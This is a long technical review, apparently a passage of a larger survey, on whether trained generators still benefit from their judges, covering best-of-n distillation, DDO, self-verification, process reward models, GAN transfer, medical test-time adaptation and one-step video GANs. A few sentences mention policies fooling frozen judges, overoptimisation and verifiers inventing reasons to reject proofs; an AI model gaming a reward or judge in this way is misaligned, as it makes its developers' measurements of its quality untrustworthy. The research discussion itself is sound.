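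The target is also the best policy under ordinary KL-penalized training when the reward r(y) is log F and β is 1/(n − 1). Substituting these into the earlier formula, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, gives π_ref(y) F^(n−1)/Z, which is the best-of-n distribution. Choosing n therefore sets the strength of the KL penalty, and n = 8 corresponds to a β of about 0.14.

A reward of log F depends only on how responses rank, and avoiding bad responses raises it more than producing excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 to the reward, while moving from the median to the 99th percentile adds 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the judge harder to exploit.

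The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, but this can spread its probability too widely. Alternatively, the policy can generate its own responses and receive log F as a reward, but this can make it collapse onto a few of them. Sessa and colleagues combined the two methods with equal weight. In a summarisation test with n = 8, the combination came close to the best-of-n distribution on both of their measures, while each method alone did well on only one. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also uses rejected samples, by training on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt.

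Imitating a large n directly takes too many samples, so BOND proceeds in small steps. Once a policy has learned best-of-2, the better of two of its responses is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original policy. Ten rounds of this, each learned perfectly, would reach best-of-1,024. The practical version draws one response from the policy and two from a slowly updated copy of it. The policy's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of the others, and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, or log 0.5, which equals log F at the median.

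On Google's open-weight language model Gemma 7B, this version earned more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO, did at any of four penalty strengths.

### What distillation leaves behind

The main BOND experiments compare the distilled policy with other trained policies, not with best-of-n sampling, so they don't show how much of best-of-n's gain the distilled policy keeps. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) includes this comparison. On controlled text generation and summarisation, best-of-n remained the most effective method, and the distilled model came closest to it. Distillation therefore lost some of the gain, though the ranking doesn't show how much, and cut the compute needed for sampling by a factor of n.

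The judge would still be useful even after perfect distillation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that one round of distillation makes the policy only as good as best-of-n sampling from the original. For n = 8, the average response would then rank at the 89th percentile of the original policy's output. Using the judge to pick the best of eight samples from the distilled policy would raise the average to about the 98th. However, this further gain is in the judge's score, so it carries the usual risk of overoptimisation.

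The same overview describes an alternative that keeps best-of-n in use and trains the policy for it. Training rewards the response the judge selects, and the reward can come from a source other than the judge, which makes the policy less sensitive to the judge's errors. A policy trained this way can benefit from varying its attempts. Suppose exactly one of two methods solves each problem, and the policy can't tell which. A single attempt succeeds half the time with either method. With two attempts and a perfect judge, always using the same method still succeeds 50% of the time, but choosing at random each time succeeds 75% of the time. Distilling best-of-n into a single sample doesn't give the policy this reason to keep both methods.

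Transferring a judge's knowledge into the generator can fail badly, as results from simulated control tasks show. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares two ways of using a value network. In the first, a model trained on example behaviour proposes several actions and the value network picks the best. In the second, a policy trained to raise the value network's score produces one action directly. On a task called Square, both methods succeeded 96% of the time, though the single-action policy took longer to learn. On Tool Hang, selection succeeded 91% of the time, while the single-action policy almost never succeeded, whatever its settings. On a puzzle task, selection reached 40%, while the single-action policy peaked at about 30% and then declined.

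That policy followed the value network's gradient instead of imitating selected actions. Training it this way, unlike selection, could make it drift towards outputs that don't resemble any in the data, as can happen when a GAN generator is trained against a frozen discriminator.

*FASTER* (2026) tested direct imitation of the selected actions. This also did substantially worse than a method that kept selection but applied it to the input noise before generating an action. The paper attributes this to the value network's continual updates, which kept changing the target that the policy had to imitate. That explanation wouldn't apply to distilling a frozen judge.

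### A generator that serves as its own discriminator

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, removed the separate judge from training as well. Their method, DDO, improves a finished image generator in much the same way that DPO trains a policy without a separate reward model. One round works like this:

1. Make two copies of the generator and freeze one as the reference.
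2. Draw real images from the training data and generated ones from the frozen reference.
3. Score each image with D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + p_ref(x)), where p(x) is its probability under the trainable copy and p_ref(x) its probability under the reference.
4. Adjust the trainable copy to reduce the ordinary discriminator loss.

The trainable copy then becomes the reference for the next round.

D(x) matches the best possible discriminator's score only if p(x) equals the image's probability in the real data. In the earlier two-outcome example, the best discriminator against an 80/20 generator scores A at 0.385 and B at 0.714. The trainable copy can produce those scores only by giving A and B a probability of 0.5 each. Learning to discriminate is therefore the same as learning to generate, and the result is a single network of the original size.

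The method needs to calculate, or at least approximate, the probability of an image. Diffusion models and models that generate an image piece by piece can do this, but an ordinary GAN generator can't. Zheng and colleagues applied it to EDM and EDM2, two strong families of diffusion models:

| Model and dataset | Published FID | FID when retested | FID after DDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM, CIFAR-10 by class | 1.79 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
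| EDM2-S, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L, ImageNet at 512 × 512 | 2.06 | 1.96 | 1.26 |

Further training with the original loss brought no improvement, so the gains don't come merely from training for longer.

On CIFAR-10, DDO can also be compared with a method that keeps the discriminator. Discriminator guidance, developed by Kim and colleagues, lowered EDM's FID from 1.79 to 1.64, but it nearly doubled the parameters, from 56 million to 107 million, and raised network evaluations per image from 35 to 53. DDO reached 1.58 after one round and 1.30 after many, with no extra computation per image. This is good evidence that training can give the generator the improvement a discriminator would have provided. However, nobody tried discriminator guidance on the improved model, so a new discriminator might still have detected flaws in its images.

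DDO also relies on outside judgement more than its theory suggests. The logarithm of an image's probability can run into the thousands, so Zheng and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by a small number β, typically 0.01 to 0.1. With β below 1, the model that minimizes the loss overshoots the data. In the two-outcome example, a β of 0.5 would turn the 80/20 generator into a 20/80 one. Training has to stop before that point, and after each round Zheng and colleagues kept the version that performed best across many settings.

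If FID guided those choices, as seems likely, the final scores may overstate the method's quality. When they shrank the 512 × 512 images to 256 × 256, the FID was still 1.26, lower than the 1.68 that Kim and colleagues reported for real validation images. The two evaluations may differ, but generated images can't be more realistic than real photographs, so small differences in FID at this level probably mean little.

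### Training with a verifier in the loop

A verifier can also contribute to training without supplying the reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) used a loop in which a generator solves a problem and a verifier either accepts the solution or explains what is wrong with it. If the verifier rejects the solution, the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. Both models started as Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters.

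Qwen3-8B, used as a verifier, often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but it finds more flaws when it can compare the solution with a correct one. Wu and Raghunathan trained the verifier to give the same feedback without the correct solution as it gives with it.

They then froze the verifier and continued training a generator that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, so the generator couldn't raise it by fooling the verifier, as other policies had done with their frozen judges.

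The generator's first attempts improved even though no verifier was present when it wrote them. On hard problems, which the original Qwen3-8B solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On the hardest ones, which it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. More training with the ordinary method gave no gain. The paper describes this control as using the same number of steps in one place and the same compute in another, but these aren't equivalent, because a step with several revisions takes more compute.

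With the verifier present, accuracy in the final round rose by 33%. This measures how much the generator and verifier improved as a pair, whereas the 30% figure measures how much the generator improved on its own. Wu and Raghunathan don't state the baseline for the 33%, but it was presumably the earlier generator working with the same verifier.

Neither figure shows what the finished generator would lose without its verifier. The combined results for both sets of problems come closer:

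| Generator's training | First attempt (%) | After 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Continued from partial correct solutions | 29.1 | 38.5 |
| In the loop, checking itself | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The generator trained with the verifier gained another 12.1 points when it could use the verifier's feedback, so training had not made checking redundant. But a generator that checked itself, with no trained verifier at any stage, gained 9.6 points from its 20 rounds. The trained verifier may therefore contribute only a few points, and most of the benefit may come simply from checking and revising.

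The trained verifier mattered even less for first attempts. Training with self-checks raised first-attempt accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 7.5 points when using the trained verifier. Training the generator to complete partial correct solutions, with no verifier, raised it by 5.4 points.

### Reasoning models as judges

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *Is PRM Necessary?* whether a model can become a good judge without being trained as one. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models from early 2025 that learned mathematics largely through reinforcement learning on the correctness of final answers. They tested both on ProcessBench, a collection of worked solutions. For each one, the judge must find the first wrong step or declare the solution correct.

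ProcessBench reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. On school mathematics, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 84.1% of flawed solutions and 95.3% of correct ones, for an F1 score of 89.3. A judge that accepts everything scores 0. The table gives averages over four sets of problems.

| Judge | How it became a judge | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
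| QwQ-32B | Prompt only | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompt only | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Trained on step labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained on step labels | 73.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Prompt only | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompt only | 45.5 |

Feng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and tested it during training. Its ability to judge solutions improved along with its ability to solve problems, and often improved sooner. They conclude that learning to solve problems also teaches a model to judge solutions, so separate PRMs may be unnecessary.

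The comparison has several confounds. DeepSeek-R1 is far larger than any of the PRMs, although size can't explain the result for QwQ-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as the largest PRM. Both reasoning models write a long analysis before giving a verdict, while the PRMs score the steps directly. At 7 billion parameters the order reverses, and the trained PRM scores 20 points higher than a model that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Training on step labels also seems to help a lot when the underlying model stays the same. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 45.5 with only a prompt, and its PRM counterpart scored 78.3.

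*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairer test of whether a judge needs its own training. Reasoning models fine-tuned on just 1,000 written checks of solutions were compared with the same models given only a prompt. The fine-tuned judges did better at every model size. On part of ProcessBench, they did better by 7.2% when both versions were allowed to write the same amount.

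The prompted judges often tried to solve the problem from scratch, repeated themselves endlessly or never gave a usable verdict. So some of the early improvement that Feng and colleagues saw during reinforcement learning might come from learning to finish an analysis in the required format.

### Ranking one's own answers

Feng and colleagues then used the judges to choose among 8 to 64 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on three sets of competition problems. They write in their abstract that PRMs do worse than majority voting on such models, but in their detailed results the best PRM tied with majority voting in 17 of 24 combinations of model, test and number of samples, did worse in 5 and did better in 2. Neither model was trained with this PRM, so the result doesn't show how a policy's own training judge would have performed.

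Letting each model rank its own answers worked slightly better. It beat majority voting in 13 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other 11. But the tests contained only 18 or 30 problems each, and every win was by one or two problems.

On hard problems, self-judging was close to useless. Feng and colleagues took problems that each model seldom solved and counted how many of its 64 solutions it marked as correct. On one problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 solutions, of which 2 were right. Across all its hard problems, it approved 174 solutions, of which 6 were right. That is a precision of 3%, compared with 2% for picking solutions at random.

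DeepSeek-R1 approved 202 solutions to its own hard problems, and 37 of them (18%) were right, compared with 12% for a random choice. The figure in the paper's summary, precision below 10% on difficult problems, therefore doesn't hold for both models. Either model would be unsafe as the only check on its own answers to problems near the limit of its ability.

### A prover trained to check itself

DeepSeek deliberately trained a model to check its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes the model, which writes mathematical proofs that often have no final answer for a program to check. DeepSeek first trained a language model to verify proofs. Because a verifier can be rewarded for rejecting a bad proof even when it invents the reason, DeepSeek also used "meta-verification", a further check on whether the reported faults are real.

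The verifier then helped train the prover, whose reward encouraged it to find and fix problems in its own proofs before submitting them. As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to check. The developers used more computation to verify the hard-to-check proofs, then trained the verifier further on the resulting labels, without human graders.

Here the trained generator also does the judge's work. It can both write and verify proofs, and it reviews its drafts as part of producing an answer. Skipping this review to save time would lose some of what the model learned in training. Wu and Raghunathan also cite this system as an example of using verification to turn extra test-time computation into better solutions.

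They also tried a meta-verifier on their own 8-billion-parameter verifier, and it had little effect. This wasn't a direct replication, because they had to use GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's meta-verifier.

### When checking is easier than generating

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why training a judge on preferences and then using it to train a generator beats training the generator directly on the same preferences. This is surprising because passing the preferences through a judge can only lose information, and responses sampled from the generator add none. Of the explanations the paper considers, the one with the most support depends on a gap in difficulty between generating responses and verifying them.

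Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, while finding the two factors of 8,051 requires a search. In tasks like this, a simple model can learn from limited data to check answers. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the generators that do well under some simple checker, a much smaller set than all possible generators.

Swamy and colleagues make this argument about training, but it also bears on whether the judge is still useful afterwards. If checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, a judge offers little that the generator couldn't learn directly, and nearly all of the judge's knowledge can be transferred. If checking is much easier, the judge may be accurate about answers that the generator still can't find reliably. For example, a network that has learned to multiply can reject wrong factors immediately but may need many guesses to find the right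 ones. Distilling the judge into a generator that answers in one pass would then lose something, because the generator would have to replace the whole search. A reasoning model is better able to do this because it can guess, check and try again within a single response.

Feng and colleagues' data show such a gap within individual models. They divided the ProcessBench problems by whether each model could solve them, and counted how often it judged other solutions to those problems correctly:

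| Model | Problems it solved (%) | Problems it failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 83 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82 | 69 |

The two reasoning models correctly judged about 70% of solutions to problems they had failed to solve, so they could check more than they could produce. Their accuracy was 11 to 12 points lower on these problems than on problems they had solved. Part of that drop may reflect the difficulty of the problems, but it also means that a generator's own checks are least reliable on the problems it fails to solve, where they are most needed.

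Evidence from outside the model can help with such blind spots. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that train on unlabelled problems and treat their own majority vote as the correct answer. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common. Liao and colleagues had a language model translate each solution into a short program, ran the program, and gave extra votes to solutions whose answers the program confirmed.

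Training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the plain vote raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%, and the outside check added only 1.6 points. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, where the majority is more often wrong, the plain vote raised accuracy from 7.7% to 15.8%, and the outside check raised it to 20.8%.

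## Experiments on further training and changed conditions

A trained generator may later have to produce a new kind of image, or work on scans from a machine that did not exist during its training. The developer can adapt it with the old judge, a newly trained one, or none. Image GANs allow the most direct comparison, because an experimenter can load the generator, the discriminator, both or neither from an earlier run.

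### Moving a GAN to new images

*Transferring GANs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) trained a GAN on ImageNet for 50,000 iterations, then for another 40,000 iterations on 100,000 bedroom photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The generator and discriminator each started the second stage with either ImageNet weights or random ones, and the paper tested all four combinations. The table gives the final FID for each.

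| | New discriminator | Old discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| New generator | 32.87 | 30.57 |
| Old generator | 56.16 | 24.35 |

The old generator gave the best result with its old discriminator and the worst result with a new one. A developer who had saved only the generator would have done better to train both networks from scratch. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate critic to measure the results, and its scores put the four conditions in the same order.

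A discriminator with random weights can't distinguish realistic images from unrealistic ones, but its gradients update the generator from the first step, so the generator loses much of what it had learned. This explains poor early results better than it explains an FID of 56 after 40,000 iterations. The comparison also omits an obvious remedy, freezing the generator until the new discriminator is good enough to train it. Ye and colleagues' language-model student, for example, did better when its discriminator started training first.

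Wang and colleagues give one figure per condition and don't report how much it varies over repeated runs, so the 2.3-point gain from the old discriminator alone could be due to chance. The 32-point gap between the two discriminators paired with the old generator is probably real.

Saving both the generator and the discriminator matters most when new data is scarce. With only 1,000 bedroom photographs, training from the saved pair gave an FID of 93.4, compared with 256.1 when training from scratch. With a million photographs, the FIDs were 18.5 and 21.0, respectively.

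These results come from an older type of GAN. *When, Why, and Which Pretrained GANs Are Useful?* (Grigoryev, Voynov and Babenko, 2022) found a similar pattern with StyleGAN2 at 256 × 256 pixels, although its image experiments started with either both networks pretrained or neither. On 2,608 satellite photographs of landscapes, a generator and discriminator pretrained on ImageNet reached an FID of 21.1 after the discriminator had processed a million real images. Training from scratch reached 27.4 at best, after 25 million images. On 126,000 photographs of churches, both approaches ended at about 3.0, but the pretrained pair needed 12 million images to get there, while training from scratch needed 36 million.

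Grigoryev and colleagues studied the two networks' separate roles only on a toy problem, where the data formed ten small clusters around a circle. They took 100 saved generator–discriminator pairs from an earlier run on different data and trained each pair on the clusters. Before this training, they measured how much of the new data each generator already covered, and how closely each discriminator's gradient pointed from the generated points to the nearest cluster. Higher values on both measures predicted a smaller final distance from the data, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.73 respectively. When a generator already covered most of the clusters, the quality of its discriminator made little difference.

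Grigoryev and colleagues concluded that the generator matters more, whereas Wang and colleagues had concluded that the discriminator does. The disagreement may come from the design of the toy experiment, which paired networks from the same moment of the same run, so good generators tended to come with good discriminators. No pair combined a good generator with an untrained discriminator, the condition that worsened results in Wang and colleagues' 2018 experiments. Grigoryev and colleagues still recommend that researchers publish their discriminators as well as their generators.

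A generator and discriminator saved before the end of training can also be used for further training. Fine-tuning an ImageNet GAN on photographs of flowers gave an FID of 8.31 from the best checkpoint and 8.54 from one saved halfway through ImageNet training. Training from scratch gave 10.73.

### Keeping part of the discriminator

The general image features an old discriminator has learned to detect may be more useful than its scores. Mo, Cho and Shin (2020), in *Freeze the Discriminator*, adapted a StyleGAN trained on human faces to animal faces, using about 100 images of each animal. They froze the discriminator's lower layers, which detect general features of images, and retrained only the upper layers, which turn those features into a score.

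In another experiment, the generator trained without a discriminator. It learned to reproduce each training image from that image's own noise vector, and the loss measured differences in pixels and in another network's features. The table gives the best FID during training and the FID at the end.

| Training | Cats, best | Cats, end | Dogs, best | Dogs, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 78.21 | 78.32 | 75.19 | 75.45 |
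| Old discriminator, all layers retrained | 71.76 | 73.47 | 64.28 | 67.42 |
| Old discriminator, lower layers frozen | 69.64 | 69.97 | 61.46 | 61.67 |

Training with a discriminator helped much more than freezing part of it did. Mo and colleagues say that training without one tends to produce blurry images. Freezing the lower layers mostly prevented the decline late in training, which they attribute to overfitting. With a different GAN and photographs of flowers, however, freezing improved the best FID from 27.05 to 24.80 but worsened the final FID from 32.51 to 52.92, so anyone using the method still needs to decide when to stop training.

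*On Leveraging Pretrained GANs for Generation with Limited Data* (2020) reports that the less new data there is, the more of the old discriminator is worth transferring. It also suggests using the discriminator's loss to decide when to stop training.

None of these experiments froze the whole discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar did, without changing the data, and their generators' images deteriorated badly. The upper layers have to keep learning because the generator changes, and after a move to new data they also have to learn what counts as real in that data.

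### Adapting to one medical scan at a time

Conditions can change without a new training set becoming available, as when a hospital buys a different scanner and the next patient's scan has no correct answer attached. In *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts*, Valvano, Leo and Tsaftaris (2021) extended their earlier work on keeping a discriminator to cover this situation. Their generator is a "segmentor", which turns a scan into a mask, an image marking which pixels belong to each organ. The discriminator is given only masks and learns to tell those drawn by experts from those produced by the segmentor.

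For each new scan, the method works as follows:

1. Pass the scan through a small adaptor, a network of three layers, and then through the segmentor to get a mask.
2. Score the mask with the discriminator, which learned to give real masks +1 and generated ones −1.
3. Adjust the adaptor to bring the score closer to 0, the midpoint, while leaving the segmentor and discriminator unchanged.
4. Repeat until the loss has not improved for 200 steps, or for at most 1,000 steps, and keep the mask with the lowest loss.

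This took 10 to 20 seconds per patient. The discriminator provides the only training signal, so the method can't run without it or a substitute.

Two changes to the original training were meant to make the discriminator reusable. The first was to keep corrupted masks in its training data until the end, so that it would still recognize bad masks. Valvano and colleagues made these by swapping square patches within real masks and adding noise.

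The second change was to keep the discriminator stable. Training ends when the segmentor stops improving on validation data, so if the discriminator's scores are swinging back and forth at that point, the saved copy may be a bad one. Valvano and colleagues limited how sharply the scores could change, using a gradient penalty and similar constraints, and trained the discriminator on noisy, rotated and shifted masks.

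The results are Dice scores. A Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct regions divided by their combined size, given as a percentage, so a perfect mask scores 100.

| Test | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Heart scans, stronger magnet than in training | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| Heart scans, new scanner manufacturer | 82.0 | 82.1 |
| Heart scans, few labelled patients (ACDC) | 74.2 | 75.0 |
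| Abdominal scans, few labelled patients | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Heart muscle, few labelled patients | 62.6 | 65.9 |

The average score rose in all five tests, but only two of the gains exceeded one point. For the abdominal scans, where the test set had only eight patients, the paper's table marks the gain as statistically significant but its text says it was not. The test on a new manufacturer was the clearest change in conditions and showed the smallest gain. The largest gain was on the heart-muscle scans, where the segmentor was initially weakest.

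Most of the improvement over an ordinary GAN came before the discriminator was reused. On ACDC, the ordinary GAN scored 70.0. Training with the adaptor, the stability measures and the corrupted masks raised this to 74.2, and adapting to each scan added another 0.8. Valvano and colleagues did not try adapting with a discriminator that lacked the two changes. The experiment therefore shows that the changes produced a better segmentor, but does not directly test whether reuse depends on them.

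Adapting to the discriminator for too long can also make the masks worse. In the first version of the method, Valvano and colleagues found that this could happen after about 100 steps, and they settled on 50 for every scan. The later stopping rule replaced that fixed number, but it can't prevent a more basic error. The discriminator isn't given the scan, so it will accept a mask that would fit another patient's heart. In a few cases, adaptation made such errors larger. Valvano and colleagues propose also requiring the system to be able to reconstruct the scan, and report that this makes adaptation more reliable.

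A developer who had discarded the discriminator could train a substitute, so the main benefit of keeping it is avoiding that separate training. An existing method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns from correct masks how to repair damaged ones. In the first version of the work, the discriminator and the autoencoder gave similar gains. In the extended version, the discriminator did significantly better in most comparisons, but the autoencoder did better on scans from the new manufacturer.

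The discriminator also remained necessary as adaptation continued. When the adaptor kept its changes from one ACDC patient to the next, the average Dice score rose only from 75.0 to 75.1, and steps per adaptation fell only from 322 to 315.

### Rewards learned from an expert's behaviour

Imitation learning trains a policy from recordings of an expert, such as a person controlling a robot, without a stated reward. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, a method modelled on GANs. Its discriminator takes a state (the situation the robot is in) and an action, and estimates whether the pair came from the expert or the policy. The policy is rewarded for pairs that look like the expert's.

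If training succeeds, the best discriminator gives every pair a score of one half, as in a perfectly trained GAN. Every action that the policy or the expert takes then earns the same reward, so the finished discriminator can't teach a new policy which of those actions to prefer. During training, it only has to show which small change would make the current policy more like the expert, so the paper calls it a "local cost function". *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, because GAIL does not recover the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) warns that the rewards GAIL learns may not correspond to a true reward.

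A discriminator saved before it becomes uninformative may also have learned to reward the expert's route to a goal instead of the goal itself. For example, suppose a room has two doors and only the left one opens. The expert always goes left to reach an object outside, so the discriminator learns to reward going left. If someone later locks the left door and opens the right one, the old discriminator will still reward a new policy for going to the locked door.

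Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method on which AIRL-S builds, tries to separate the goal from the route. It splits the discriminator's score for moving from state s to state s′ into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the reward for being in a state, h estimates how promising a state is, and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. When the discounted scores are summed over a long run, each later state's h is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. Only −h for the starting state remains, and the policy's actions don't change it. Dropping h therefore doesn't change which behaviour is best, and g can serve as the reusable reward.

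In the example, g should reward reaching the object, while h accounts for the advantage of standing near the door that used to open. This works only if g can't depend on the action. Otherwise, g could reward turning left, and the reward would still reflect the old layout of the room.

Fanconi and colleagues applied related methods to language models, and their judges also transferred between subjects. Reranking the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's answers with judges trained alongside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B improved accuracy in all 18 combinations of judge and test. A Llama-based judge trained on medical questions added 12.1 points on school mathematics, as much as one trained on school mathematics. But these judges only chose among finished answers, so the results don't show that a new policy could train against them.

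### When a reward model goes out of date

As a policy drifts away from a reward model's training data, the model's scores can become misleading even if people's preferences stay the same. But the reward model's accuracy can also drop without the model getting worse, because the responses it compares have become closer in quality. Suppose two responses to a prompt typically differ by 2 points of true quality early in training. Under the usual preference model, a labeller picks the better one 88% of the time. If both responses later become good and differ by only 0.5 points, the labeller picks the better one 62% of the time. Even a reward model that scored every response at its true quality would then agree with labellers less often.

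To find out whether an old reward model is out of date, a developer should collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model on some of them, and test both models on the rest. If the new model does no better, the comparisons have become harder and replacing the old model won't help. A drop from the old model's original test score could mean either that the model is out of date or that the comparisons are harder.

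An out-of-date judge can often be the starting point for a new one. Bou and colleagues updated the judge throughout their run on grant abstracts and kept two copies of it. One copy learned from each batch, while the other set the rewards and moved only part of the way towards the first at each update, so the reward changed smoothly. Anyone who wants to resume such a run should save both copies and the policy's earlier outputs, which the judge also trained on.

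Some further training needs no learned judge. Bou and colleagues compared three ways to train a model on tasks with checkable answers. One trained it to imitate the reference answers, another used an exact checker as the reward, and the third used a judge that trained alongside the model. One task, labelled "chemical formulas" in the table, was to work out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

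| Training | Multiplication (%) | Arithmetic puzzle (%) | Chemical formulas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| Exact checker | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |
| Best co-trained judge | 94.9 | 87.8 | 81.6 |

Imitation failed at multiplication, probably because the reference answers contained no working for the model to learn from. On chemical formulas, imitation easily beat both kinds of reinforcement learning, and training with the judge worked better than training with the exact checker. When every answer in a group is wrong, an exact checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns nothing, but a judge can still score the nearly correct ones higher. The judge-trained policies also trained for longer, which may account for some of their advantage.

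### Which judges to save

A developer who expects to adapt a GAN should save its discriminator, especially if the new dataset will be small. The discriminator takes little space to store, and in the only comparison described here that tested all four combinations, reusing the old generator without it gave worse results than reusing neither network. The discriminator does have to resume training along with the generator. A developer who instead wants to keep it frozen and use it to correct individual outputs, as in the medical work, has to plan for that during the original training.

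Saving the human comparisons used to train a reward model is usually safer than saving its weights. A developer can use the comparisons to train a judge built on a newer language model. The results of *RewardBench 2* suggest this may be necessary if the policy also moves to a new model. The old comparisons don't cover the new policy's responses, so the developer will also need to collect some new comparisons.

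A value network is worth saving with the exact policy it was trained on, because it can help resume an interrupted run. If the policy or reward changes, the network needs further training before its scores are reliable again.

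## Released and deployed systems: which keep their judges

Developers usually leave the discriminator out of the finished system, just as they usually delete PPO's value network. Audio codecs such as SoundStream and EnCodec are a common example. They compress a recording into a short series of codes, and a decoder rebuilds the sound from them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers still commonly train codecs against a discriminator, and that music generators such as MusicLM and MusicGen depend on these codecs. Many speech vocoders, which turn a chart of a sound's frequencies into a waveform, also learned from a discriminator, as did many of the decoders that turn a diffusion model's compressed output into pixels.

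In these systems, a decoder normally gives only one output for each input, so a discriminator has little to choose from. A developer could use the discriminator's gradient to correct that output, but this would take several extra passes, and the decoder often has to keep up with live playback.

### A video generator that runs once

One-step image and video generators can produce many different outputs for the same prompt, so a discriminator could choose among them. The largest example described here is Adversarial Post-Training (APT), which Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*. APT starts with a diffusion model that takes 25 steps to make a video. It distils this model into a one-step generator, whose output is very blurry, and then trains the generator against a discriminator that has access to real images and videos.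 Mao and colleagues group APT with SDXL-Lightning and other fast generators that learned from a discriminator.

Lin and colleagues say their model may be the largest GAN ever reported, at about 16 billion parameters. This figure almost certainly counts both networks, since the generator and the discriminator have about 8 billion parameters each. Only the generator is needed to make a video. At two bytes per parameter, keeping the discriminator loaded would take another 16 gigabytes of memory.

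The generator makes a two-second clip at 1280 × 720 pixels. On one Nvidia H100 processor, this takes 6.03 seconds: 0.28 to encode the prompt, 2.65 for the generator's single pass and 3.10 to decode the result. Eight H100s reduce the total to 1.97 seconds, so the system can generate video in real time. The original diffusion model needs 50 passes, two for each of its 25 steps.

Best-of-n would quickly use up this speed advantage. The discriminator has nearly the same design as the generator, so scoring a clip should take about as long as generating one. The discriminator scores the compressed video, so only the highest-scoring clip needs decoding. The first row of the table is a measured time, and the other rows are total times estimated on this basis.

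| Method | One H100 (seconds) | Eight H100s (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step generator alone | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Best of 2 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Best of 8 | 45.8 | 9.5 |
| Best of 25 | 135.9 | 26.5 |
| Original diffusion model | 135.9 | 26.5 |

Even with eight processors, choosing between two clips takes longer than playing one. Choosing among 25 takes as long as running the diffusion model that APT was meant to speed up. If each of the eight processors handled its own candidate, best-of-8 would take about 7 seconds, still too slow for live video. Mao and colleagues note that a service may run its generator millions of times, so the extra computation would also add up.

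Scoring might take even longer than the table assumes. The discriminator started as a copy of the diffusion model, which takes the video's noise level as an input. Lin and colleagues give the discriminator clean videos with varying noise settings and define the true score as the average over those settings. They use one random setting per clip during training, but a reliable ranking might need several.

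A developer with time for one more pass could also use it to run the generator for a second step. Lin and colleagues asked people to compare APT's videos with those of the 25-step model, and subtracted the share of comparisons that APT lost from the share it won. On visual fidelity, APT scored +10.4% with one step and +32.3% with two. On structural integrity, which covers errors such as malformed bodies, it scored −38.5% with one step and −31.3% with two. More than two steps added visible flaws, so a judge might be a better use of any further time, though Lin and colleagues don't report testing this.

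Lin and colleagues' discriminator would probably still have been useful after training. It could always tell generated outputs from real ones before training converged, and they suspect that the one-step generator lacks the capacity to fix its structural errors. The discriminator might therefore detect faults that the generator can't remove. Developers may leave it out because of the cost or out of habit, so its absence isn't good evidence that it would be useless.

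### Judging a live stream

A judge of streamed video may need to see later frames, which don't exist yet when the current one is generated. Li, Zeng and colleagues (*AAD-1*, 2026) trained a generator that starts from one image and makes a video piece by piece, for uses such as games. In an earlier system, the discriminator judged each frame using only the frames before it, so each new frame could look realistic even as the video gradually froze on its opening image.

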